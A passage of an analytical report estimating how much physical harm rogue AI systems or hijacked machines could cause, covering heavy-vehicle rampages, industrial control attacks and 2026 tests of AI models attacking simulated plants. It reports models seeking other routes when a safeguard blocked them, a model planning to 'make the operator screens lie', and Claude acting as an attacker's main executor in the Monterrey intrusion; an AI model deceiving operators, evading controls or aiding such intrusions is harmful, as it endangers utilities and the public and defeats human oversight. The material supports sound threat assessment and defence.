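Granby is the most expensive case of its kind. Four earlier rampages with heavy vehicles did much less damage, even though two of the drivers used tanks.

| Place and vehicle | Duration | Cost at the time | Casualties | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannheim, 1982: M60 tank | 45 to 90 minutes | About 2 million Deutschmarks | Four injured; the driver drowned | The driver reversed off a bridge into a river |
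| Perth, 1993: armoured personnel carrier | 95 minutes | No total known; 12 vehicles and several buildings damaged | No deaths | Special forces officers dropped tear gas inside |
| San Diego, 1995: M60 tank | 25 minutes | $149,201 in compensation | No bystanders hurt; police shot the driver dead | The tank hit a motorway barrier and lost a track |
| Alma, Colorado, 1998: front-end loader | Up to 7½ hours, including the driver's time on the run | At least $100,000 | The driver shot a former mayor dead before taking the loader | Police found the driver in a nearby grove |

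None of the five rampages is known to have ended because the fuel ran out. The San Diego tank had a range of nearly 300 miles and covered six. A rough calculation shows how little a larger tank would have helped. Suppose that machines have an average working time of two hours, as in Granby, and that each has the same chance of getting stuck, breaking or being stopped in any hour. The share still moving after *t* hours is then

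share = e^(−t/2)

A D11 working at high load can run for 18 hours on a full tank. The chance that a hijacked machine would still be running after that long is about one in 8,000, so if a thousand started together, probably none would use up a full tank. The average running time would be longer on open ground with nobody nearby, but a bulldozer would also have little to destroy there.

A heavy machine that gets stuck usually stays that way for some time. The National Guard planned to send two more tanks to help move the one in San Diego. In Mannheim, three armoured recovery vehicles failed to pull the tank out of the river, and a floating crane lifted it out the next day.

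A hijacked machine may be harder to stop than these in one respect, because it has no driver. In Perth and San Diego, people ended the rampage by getting at the driver. Tear gas would do nothing to a bulldozer run by software, and a police negotiator would be little use. But an ordinary bulldozer has no armour. Heemeyer protected his cameras with three inches of bulletproof plastic, whereas a normal machine's cameras might be blocked with paint. Its hoses and radiator are also much easier to damage. On balance, an unarmoured machine with no driver is probably easier to stop than Heemeyer's was, if someone is willing to go near it.

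### One machine and a thousand

The San Diego and Granby figures give a low and a high case for the model. The table uses 2025 prices and assumes that all the machines start at once, each does as much damage as the original vehicle, and no two destroy the same property. The last row also assumes that only one machine in four starts within reach of anything valuable, because many building sites, quarries and mines are some way from other buildings.

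| | San Diego case | Granby case |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per hour | $0.7 million | $5.6 million |
| Working time | 25 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| One machine | $0.3 million | $12 million |
| 1,000 machines | $0.3 billion | $12 billion |
| 1,000 machines, one in four within reach | $0.08 billion | $3 billion |

A single machine causes a local disaster in either case. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, where "Bounded" loss of control begins at 62 points, one Granby bulldozer scores 48. A thousand of them score 68, and a thousand San Diego tanks score 58. The second premise is therefore a good reason to think that one machine can do only limited harm, but it doesn't limit the number of machines.

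The Granby column is probably too high for ordinary bulldozers. Heemeyer had armour, a list of targets and eighteen months to prepare, and he attacked the centre of a town he knew well. The San Diego column may be too low for a machine steered at buildings, because that driver mostly stayed on roads and hit cars and poles. A total of about a billion dollars seems reasonable for a thousand unarmoured machines, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five either way. Nobody could hijack a thousand bulldozers near towns today unless far more of them can drive under software control than is currently known.

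The number of machines could also affect the working time, an effect the model leaves out. If a thousand bulldozers were spread across a thousand towns, each would face a whole police force, as in Granby. If they were all in one city, they would outnumber the people and equipment able to block them, and most would run until they got stuck. However, a maker that still controlled its servers might be able to stop them all remotely, as with Yarbo's mowers.

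Deaths are harder to estimate than the cost of damage. None of the five vehicles killed a bystander, but five is a small sample. If every rampage had a 45 per cent chance of killing a bystander, five in a row without a bystander death would still happen about one time in twenty. The record is therefore consistent with the possibility that a thousand machines could kill people in hundreds of places. These drivers also mostly targeted property, while others have deliberately driven into people, with much worse results.

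The dollar figures also don't measure the loss of services. The San Diego driver knocked over enough utility poles to cut off electricity to about 5,100 households, yet the gas and electricity company received only about $41,000 in compensation. In Alma the driver rammed the water treatment plant and left the town without water. A thousand drives like the one in San Diego, in different places, would black out about five million households until crews replaced the poles, which would be large-scale harm even if the cost in dollars were modest.

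### Where the estimate fails

The model assumes that harm builds up steadily over the working time, but in a crowd it would not. Granby's residents had a warning, and most people can outrun a machine that moves at 5 miles per hour. But a machine that started up beside a packed queue or a crowded market could kill people in its first few seconds, and whether it stopped two minutes or two hours later would make little difference. If a thousand machines started at once, the people nearest to each would have no warning.

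A fuel depot is different because most of the energy comes from the target, so the damage from an explosion doesn't depend on how much the bulldozer can destroy in an hour. Heemeyer fired 15 bullets at a propane yard where some of the tanks could hold 30,000 gallons, and then shot at electrical transformers nearby. The tanks did not explode, but the sheriff's department said that if they had, anyone within half a mile could have been in danger, including a dozen police officers and the residents of a housing complex for elderly people.

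The same applies to a dam, where the water would do the damage, but a dam is a much harder target for a bulldozer. A large earth dam can contain several million cubic yards of material, comparable to the 5.65 million that the D11 moves in a year in its maker's example. A breach would require moving only part of that, but the machine would have to dig for a long time in plain view, and dam operators can lower the water or send people to stop the machine. A quick breach is therefore unlikely, but the possible harm is no smaller.

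A bulldozer that breaks down on a railway line could still cause harm. The model sets the damage to zero as soon as the machine stops, but a hundred tonnes of steel on the track remains dangerous until the railway has halted its trains. The harm depends on how quickly somebody reports the obstruction and how much distance a train needs to stop.

Machines that refuelled each other would remove only one of the second premise's four limits, and that limit was never the decisive one in the five rampages. To keep going for weeks, a fleet would also need machines that could pull others out of basements, replace hoses and fit new tracks, and robots that can maintain other robots are much harder to build than a driverless fuel truck. Until such robots exist, mutual refuelling could help only the few machines that had avoided every obstacle for a whole day.

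### Driverless taxis in a blackout

The outside support a machine needs can include working traffic lights as well as fuel and mechanics. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

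During the blackout, Waymo's cars still had charge and working sensors. The company explained a few days later that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the system coped in most cases. But the fleet depended on a small group of people, and a single event could overwhelm them.

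This gives some support to the second premise, since the cars stopped when the help they needed came too slowly. It is weaker evidence about a hijacked fleet, because Waymo had designed its cars to wait when in doubt, and an intruder who controlled the driving software might be able to remove that rule. A hijacked car could then drive on without confirmation, but would probably crash sooner. The San Francisco cars also caused trouble because they had stopped. A few dozen stalled vehicles at key junctions can hold up buses and ambulances, and they need no fuel to stay there until someone moves them.

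## From network access to physical damage

Fuel and basements don't limit the harm an intruder could do through waterworks or refrigeration plants, because the water, chlorine or pressurised gas is already on site and the intruder supplies only the commands. The third premise, that commanding equipment is not the same as breaking it, matters more.

An attack on a plant can have four outcomes, and each usually requires more of the intruder than the one above it in the table.

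| Outcome | What it means | What the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The intruder can log in to the control network or send messages to its controllers | A route and usually a password |
| Loss of view | Operators see blank screens or false readings | Control of the screens or of the data behind them |
| Interruption of service | The equipment stops until somebody restarts it | A command that the controller obeys |
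| Destruction of equipment | Somebody has to repair or replace the equipment | A damaging state that lasts long enough and gets past every protection |

### Why it is easier to stop a plant than to wreck it

Many controllers are directly on the internet, often because vendor contracts require a connection for remote maintenance, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Help Net Security reports that the attempts to change a value all came from one machine, so nearly all of this activity only read values.

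To blind the operators, an intruder has to find the computer that runs their screens and disable it or feed it false data. The plant may keep running, because a PLC doesn't need the screens. The pump below the hillside tank would still start and stop at its two marks. Harm follows only if something else goes wrong while nobody can see it, or if the operators act on a false reading.

To stop a pump, an intruder only needs to send a command that its controller accepts. Engineers make machines easy to stop because off is normally the safe state. Wrecking the pump is harder because the intruder has to find one of the few combinations of speed, pressure and temperature that damage that particular machine, then hold it in that state despite the interlocks.

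Some protection has no electronics at all. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut against the pressure in a vessel, and the valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring:

opening pressure = spring force / area of the disc

With a force of 2,000 newtons on a disc of 10 square centimetres, the valve opens at 2 million pascals, about 20 times atmospheric pressure. Nobody can change the force or the disc's area over a network. But a relief valve only prevents the vessel from bursting, and doesn't protect the compressor beside it or the food in the cold room.

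Many interlocks work by shutting the plant down, so they turn attempted destruction into an interruption. That is better for the owner, but it also gives attackers an easy way to cause interruptions. On 5 April 2026 a student in Taiwan imitated a general alarm on the radio system of the high-speed railway. The brakes on four trains worked as designed, stopping them for 48 minutes without a crash, according to *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), a review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial-security team of the Russian company Kaspersky.

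A switch or setting on the machine itself can also block remote commands. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, a local setting blocked one attempt to start a motor remotely, although Help Net Security reports that the AI models often found another way when something stopped them.

### Operators who could not see their plant

In March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, a city of about 48,000 people, found ransomware on their SCADA server. They ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, until they had a replacement server, and it kept working throughout, Kaspersky ICS CERT reports. Residents were not affected. The intruders left a message but didn't directly ask for money, and the city did not know which kind of ransomware it was.

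The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was much larger. During snowstorms and low temperatures, the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyber-incident team, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. Many sites lost their communications and remote control, but electricity generation and heating continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. Poland later said that the evidence pointed to hackers "directly linked to the Russian services", according to Newsday. This is good evidence for the third premise, because capable attackers who wanted destruction did not interrupt the heat supply, even in severe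 winter weather.

Sweden's civil defence minister said a heating plant's built-in security protection stopped another attack in spring 2025. The protection might have been an interlock or only a firewall, so the case is weak evidence about which kind works.

False readings have done little damage so far. Intruders changed the displayed fuel levels at American petrol stations whose tank gauges were online without a password, and officials reported no physical harm. US officials suspect hackers linked to Iran but may never be able to prove it. A wrong fuel level is mostly a nuisance, but these gauges also detect leaks, and a false reading could hide one.

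An intruder who hides the plant's condition from its operators and disables its protection at the same time is more worrying. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* reports that CISA has described attackers who falsified SCADA displays and disabled the alarm and shutdown logic in PLCs. The equipment can then run normally for weeks until an ordinary fault occurs and the disabled logic fails to shut it down. The attacker would need very little knowledge of the process, since the fault would create the damaging conditions. A float switch or a relief valve would still work, however.

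### Water and power interruptions in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state IT agency's statement in Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. The worst known effect was in Braham, a town of about 1,800 people, where an operator found on the Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The city asked residents to use as little water as possible. The town's water tower kept the supply going, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026) in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*. Mondaq reports that one Minnesota plant, apparently Braham's, was offline for a few hours.

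The effects were milder elsewhere in the state. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost mobile communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, so it ran them manually, according to The Hacker News (2026). Maple Plain declared a local emergency but maintained its services. State officials said the attacks had not affected the safety of drinking water, and they did not give a total number of people affected.

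Minnesota was part of a wider campaign. At the end of July, the FBI counted at least seven states, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* cites at least 12, a figure from the technology site The Register. The numbers probably differ because a system can be targeted without reporting a disruption. In the cases the FBI described, the attackers locked operators out and cut controllers off from the network. Some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports, and some told residents to boil their water.

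A pump failure can lead to a boil-water notice even if nobody has touched the treatment chemicals. Pressure in a water main normally pushes water out through any small cracks, but when the pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep in. An intruder who interrupts pumping can therefore create a health hazard without intending to or knowing anything about water treatment.

No government had officially blamed anyone for the American water attacks by 9 November, according to Montana Public Radio. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that, according to unnamed officials, US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota. Two groups with links to Iran claimed responsibility, but such groups have an interest in claiming attacks that frighten people.

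Less is known about the British power plant that an attack shut down in July. The Sunday Telegraph, cited by The Irish Times (2026), reported that the shutdown lasted four days. The attribution to hackers linked to Iran also comes from newspaper reports. The UK energy department confirmed only an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk. No household is known to have lost electricity. Help Net Security calls the site a gas-turbine plant, but Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote in late August that the type of plant was still unknown. SecurityWeek pointed out that it can't have been a major plant, because the shutdown stayed secret for a month and people would have noticed a major plant shutting down immediately.

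These interruptions fall well short of large-scale harm. The hundred or so water systems that CISA counted are about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and most of those in Minnesota kept supplying water. But the attackers seem to have needed only exposed controllers and default or missing passwords. A lack of process knowledge did not stop them, so it would not stop an AI system that attacked a thousand utilities in the same way. The harm would depend on how long the water stored in towers lasted and how quickly crews could restore the controllers.

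### Centrifuges, compressors and refrigerators

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software destroying industrial equipment. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin gas at very high speed. Stuxnet occasionally made some of them run at damaging speeds while operators saw recorded readings of normal operation. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in December 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, mostly over a few months around the start of that year. Stuxnet is not known to have injured anyone.

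Stuxnet took years to prepare. Symantec, a security company, later traced its development to 2005, and the New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer, found that an early version interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he argued that the attackers could have caused sudden, catastrophic damage but chose slow wear so that Iran would blame its own poor engineering. If he was right, the attackers could have destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges.

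An intruder damaged an Israeli food plant in May 2026 without needing a specially built program. The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings and alarm limits, and engineers restored it the same night, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration and left valves in the wrong positions. The relief valves opened and vented the gas, which presumably prevented an explosion, but liquid carbon dioxide got into the compressors, which can compress only gas, and destroyed three of them.

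The plant's mechanical protection thus worked, but the safety limits set in a controller failed because the intruder had changed them. Recovery took most of a week, partly because the replacement compressors didn't match the old ones. No injuries were reported, and the effect on the food supply seems to have been negligible. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it says the Iranian state uses. French agencies later said the name was a front for Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

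The ZionSiphon malware, by contrast, never harmed anything. It was meant to raise chlorine and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and its code contained a message about poisoning the population, according to SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities*. The security company Darktrace analysed a copy that first appeared on 29 June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The malware was supposed to check whether it had reached an Israeli target, but an error in that check made it delete itself. The messages in the code suggest that anti-Israel hackers wrote it, but nobody has publicly identified them.

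Darktrace thought that a working version could have done real damage. That seems overstated, because the function meant to change the chlorine level only added text to a file, and the code for communicating with controllers was incomplete. Most of the work would have remained even after the targeting error was fixed. The copy may also have been an early draft, in which case it is weak evidence of what its makers could eventually have built.

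The attack on French refrigerators in October 2026 is the hardest case for the third premise. In one night, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigeration units at about 700 shops, slaughterhouses and food factories. At least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or had outdated software. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, and staff at French blood banks had to move some blood to other cold stores.

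France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its intelligence services officially blamed Shahid Kaveh. Iran routinely denies such operations. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* puts the food losses in the tens of millions of euros. A loss of €30 million would average about €43,000 per site and give the whole attack a score of about 51 on the scale of Stix and colleagues, slightly above the Granby bulldozer. Nobody is known to have died, but several refrigerators burned because of a command that takes no specialist knowledge to understand.

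### How scarce process knowledge is

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls many recent attempted attacks on industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy" but singles out the food-plant intruders for their knowledge of refrigeration. Help Net Security goes further, concluding that destructive attacks are rare because such knowledge is scarce.

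The food plant shows how specific this knowledge can be. After the intruder erased the configuration, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to find out which sensor or motor it connected to. This took days, even though they had the drawings and access to the machine. A stranger on the network would find it harder, unless the controller's files listed the connections. The man who released sewage at Maroochy, Australia, in 2000 had worked for the firm that installed the controls, so he didn't face this problem.

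The French refrigerators show the limits of the claim. Nobody needs an engineering degree to know that heat spoils food, and the attackers could use much the same method at every shop. A simple way to think about this is to separate the effort of getting in from the effort of learning the equipment:

total effort = (effort to enter one site × number of sites) + (effort to learn one design × number of designs)

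Suppose, for illustration, that entering a site takes one hour and learning a design takes 2,000 hours, about a year of work. Attacking 700 sites with the same equipment would then take 2,700 hours, or less than four hours each. If all 700 plants were different, it would take about 1.4 million hours, or 2,001 hours each. The need for process knowledge is therefore a strong barrier to attacks on refineries and chemical works, which are mostly one of a kind, but a weak one for mass-produced equipment. The standard equipment in small waterworks, shops and buildings is closer to the refrigerators than to the refineries.

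In some cases, it is at least as plausible that destruction is rare because states with skilled engineers fear retaliation. US agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state group had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently for use in a conflict. If such a group holds back because it fears war, its restraint is not evidence that it lacks the skill to cause physical damage. An AI system with no territory or population to lose might not respond to the same threats.

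Publicly known attacks are also a biased sample, because clumsy attackers are easier to catch. Researchers recently discovered fast16, a program from 2005 that subtly falsified engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions. It did not tamper with machinery, but the people whose results it spoiled would have had no sign that anything was wrong. It stayed hidden for about two decades, and Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks its makers used it. People may have mistaken other skilled sabotage for bad luck or poor workmanship.

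Finally, an AI could cause harm by accident, without understanding the industrial process. The *Guide to Industrial Control Systems Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a security test at a natural gas utility in which consultants strayed into the control network and locked up the SCADA system. The utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. In another case, a routine scan made a chip factory's control system hang and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Anthropic's research model did something broadly similar when it scanned outside targets, and some old controllers can't handle unexpected messages. Harm of this kind would usually be small, since a random fault is much more likely to stop a machine than to wreck it.

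### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, explains the modest results of cyberattacks differently. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that attackers want speed, intensity and control, but that improving one usually worsens at least one of the others. Speed is how quickly they can prepare and carry out an operation, intensity is how much damage or disruption it causes, and control is whether the target system behaves, and the effects turn out, as the attacker intends.

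The reason is that a hacker depends on systems that somebody else designed and owns. Finding their flaws, learning how they behave and staying hidden all take time, so a hurried operation is more likely to fail or have unintended effects. A more intense operation usually has to reach more systems or more sensitive ones, which makes the victim more likely to discover it early. Maschmeyer tested this idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine, including the 2015 and 2016 attacks on its power grid, and found that they brought Russia little strategic benefit.

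Stuxnet fits the theory well. Its makers spent years on it and accepted slow damage in return for secrecy. They still lost some control, because the program spread to computers far outside Natanz and researchers found it. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, was faster but less controlled. It spread within hours to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. That is about as much damage as the thousand Granby bulldozers would do, although NotPetya wiped computers and left heavy equipment mostly intact.

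The French refrigerator attack fits the theory less well. It was quick and widespread, and it did more or less what the attackers wanted. In the theory's defence, the effect at each shop was modest, and Alex Orleans of the security firm Sublime Security told NPR that the Iranian unit had practised on Israeli targets before attacking the same kinds of systems in the West. But the second European wave came within about a month of the first. The trade-off is real when attackers face a new target, but it becomes much weaker once they have learned a design, because they can apparently repeat the attack quickly wherever that design is in use without losing much control.

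The theory also doesn't set a limit on how much an attacker can achieve overall. A team with more skill or more workers could act faster and cause more damage with the same degree of control, while still having to trade these off against one another. Maschmeyer's evidence comes only from Russia's campaign against Ukraine, and he mainly asked whether the operations helped Russia in that conflict. A blackout can kill someone who depends on a ventilator even if it doesn't change a government's policy.

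Control matters most to attackers who need a particular result. Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage one plant without starting a war, so they had to be careful. Rogue software that acts by mistake has no such aim, and an AI system that was indifferent to side effects could give up control to gain speed and intensity, as NotPetya's makers did. But poor control can also make an attack fail. ZionSiphon deleted itself because its makers didn't control it properly. An uncontrolled attack on industrial equipment would most often fail similarly or only stop the machines, but it could still cut off water in many towns if enough of them used the same exposed controller.

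## What AI adds to attacks on industrial equipment

Being one of a kind protects refineries and chemical works because attackers need time to learn how each plant works. If an AI system could learn a plant's design in a day, most of that protection would be lost. In 2026 three companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI models on parts of this problem. Other evidence comes from real attacks in Mexico and the United States, all of which involved people misusing AI.

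### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen published its test on 6 October 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices on a network with separate office and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) lists a SCADA platform, several PLCs, a motor with the drive that sets its speed, and a robotic arm. Booz Allen used two advanced models, which it declined to name. Its staff told the models which parts of the network were in scope and gave them general directions, but no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models had to ask a person before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect.

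*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent found a robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it within minutes. Before moving the arm, the agent worked out its protective zones and limits of movement, a modest piece of process knowledge that nobody had given it. But a robotic arm is a standard product with a manual, and its controller normally holds these limits. An agent would find much less written about the pipework of a particular refinery.

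In the SCADA test, a model tried to change what the operators see. It first edited the wrong version of the display, detected that nothing had happened, then found the right one and took over the control-room screens. It also found that a single gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, and wrote that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred this ability and that no real operator was deceived. Stuxnet controlled equipment and deceived operators at the same time, so the approach can work, but its makers also knew which speeds would damage a centrifuge.

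Other defences worked besides the local setting that blocked a remote motor start. InfoCom reports that firewalls and the separation between zones delayed or stopped certain actions, and that one controller at first rejected a stop command. A local setting protects best if someone has to change it at the machine, because retrying over a network can't turn a physical switch.

A human had to approve each step and could have stopped a mistake, so the test doesn't show how the models would have done unsupervised, though waiting for approval presumably slowed them down too. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the factory, and Eurasia Review argues that other teams would have to repeat the test to establish how broadly its results apply.

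Booz Allen ran the test itself, and it sells protection against this kind of attacker. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes one such product, which lures attacking AI agents towards decoys. But some of the company's research doesn't help sales. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the models Booz Allen tested nearly always dealt with a flaw that the testers had planted, but nine frontier models all scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. That is more reassuring for a well-maintained plant than for a small waterworks, where breaking into an old controller with a default password doesn't take that skill.

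### Frenos and the 90 per cent

The security company Frenos published a much larger test later in October, but it mostly measured planning and involved no real plants. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. Ten unnamed models received information about a target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to plan the steps towards a given objective.

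| Models | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5 to 92.9 per cent |
| Three other models that Frenos counted as frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 per cent |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model (free to download and run) | 36.2 per cent |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2 per cent |

The 90 per cent in the headlines therefore applies to three models out of ten. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the other frontier models all scored lower than the best open-weight one. With 2,520 attempts, the gap is far too large to be chance, but skill may not explain all of it, because a model that refuses to help with an attack also fails to produce a plan. Refusals are also inconsistent. In Booz Allen's research, one model declined a task that a related model, tuned for security work, carried out.

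Frenos said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the study did not show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have given the models a greater advantage. So the scores could be too high or too low as a guide to real attacks. They are also a limited measure of process knowledge, because a plan can include a sound route to a controller without including what would damage the equipment behind it.

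### An old flaw on a different controller

Forescout, another security company, tested a narrower skill. Its researchers had a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for one PLC made by the German firm WAGO, and they used Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a second WAGO model. This took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in usage fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Water utilities use these controllers, according to Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

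The researchers did a good deal of the thinking. One early session produced an exploit that didn't work, and Claude spent much of its time on false leads and unrelated code. The team then switched to a stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and directed it to the code that contained the flaw. Once the exploit worked, Claude wrote several follow-up programs within minutes.

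The fees come to about $63 an hour, not counting the researchers' own time. Whether that saved money depends on how long the same people would have needed without Claude. Understanding one particular device was slow and needed experts, but everything after that was quick. Even an intruder with complete control of a PLC still has to find out what equipment it is connected to and what would break that equipment.

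Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain". Those barriers may already be lower than its test suggests, because models stronger than Opus 4.6 existed by the time it published its findings.

### The Cooling Tower test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security products to sell, tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a company's office network. "Cooling Tower" involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

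In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

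If every step of an attack is equally likely to succeed, the success rate of the whole attack gives the chance for a single step:

chance per step = (share of attempts that succeed)^(1 / number of steps)

The model's chance of completing each step was about 98 per cent on The Last Ones and 84 per cent on Cooling Tower. The comparison is rough, since each of Cooling Tower's seven steps may involve more work than each of the thirty-two in The Last Ones. With only ten attempts, the true overall success rate on Cooling Tower could also be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But even 65 per cent would mean a chance of only 94 per cent per step, so the model was probably less reliable per step on the industrial range.

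AISI's ranges are easier to attack than real sites because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from these results how the models would do against well-defended systems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic benchmark of attacks on ordinary business networks, found that AI systems' performance varied a lot from run to run, and that they struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs when they met defences.

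An AI system that usually fails could still break into many plants if it attacked enough of them. If it succeeded in three attempts out of ten, it would probably fail on its first try against any one waterworks, but it would get into about 300 of a thousand equally weak ones. Some of the 700 failures would reveal the attack, though, and utilities that heard about it in time could disconnect.

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. At a US government test facility, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used an AI system called ALOHA to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant, so that it could improve the plant's defences. PNNL (2026), which funded the research itself, reports that this took three hours instead of the usual weeks. The result supports the security companies' claim that AI saves a lot of time. The time saved may help small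 utilities less than attackers, since someone still has to visit the pumping station and replace the old controller.

### The Monterrey intrusion

In late February 2026, the security firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an attacker who had been breaking into Mexican government organisations since December. Dragos, an industrial security firm, helped with the part concerning the water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area and examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the main technical executor of the intrusion, with OpenAI's GPT models processing the data it collected.

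The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. While exploring, Claude found the server that linked the office computers to the control systems. The attacker had not been looking for industrial equipment and had shown no real knowledge of it. Claude read the vendor's documentation and then tried to log in, but as far as Dragos could tell, the attack on the plant never achieved access, the first of the four outcomes.

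AI saved the attacker time. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intrusion and kept improving it after failures. Dragos estimates that AI cut this kind of development from days or weeks to hours. Claude also identified the link to the control systems within hours, which would normally take a person much longer.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted in an older report, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process but would not improve the work of less sophisticated ones. The Monterrey case is evidence against the second part of that prediction, because an attacker with no evident industrial knowledge learned from Claude which server mattered. But the knowledge Claude supplied was about networks and products. Nothing in the case suggests that it knew how to damage the utility's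 pumps, and a password was enough to keep it out.

Dragos says that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that some public discussion has amplified hype about autonomous attacks on infrastructure. These claims deserve some weight because Dragos sells industrial security, including the network monitoring it recommends, and has little to gain from playing the threat down.

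In this case, Claude was told to explore a network and picked out the industrial link unprompted. That weakens the assumption that a rogue agent busy with another task would have no reason to go near machinery. But Claude was already helping with a break-in, and an agent searching for health statistics would have less reason to see a water utility's server as a valuable target.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

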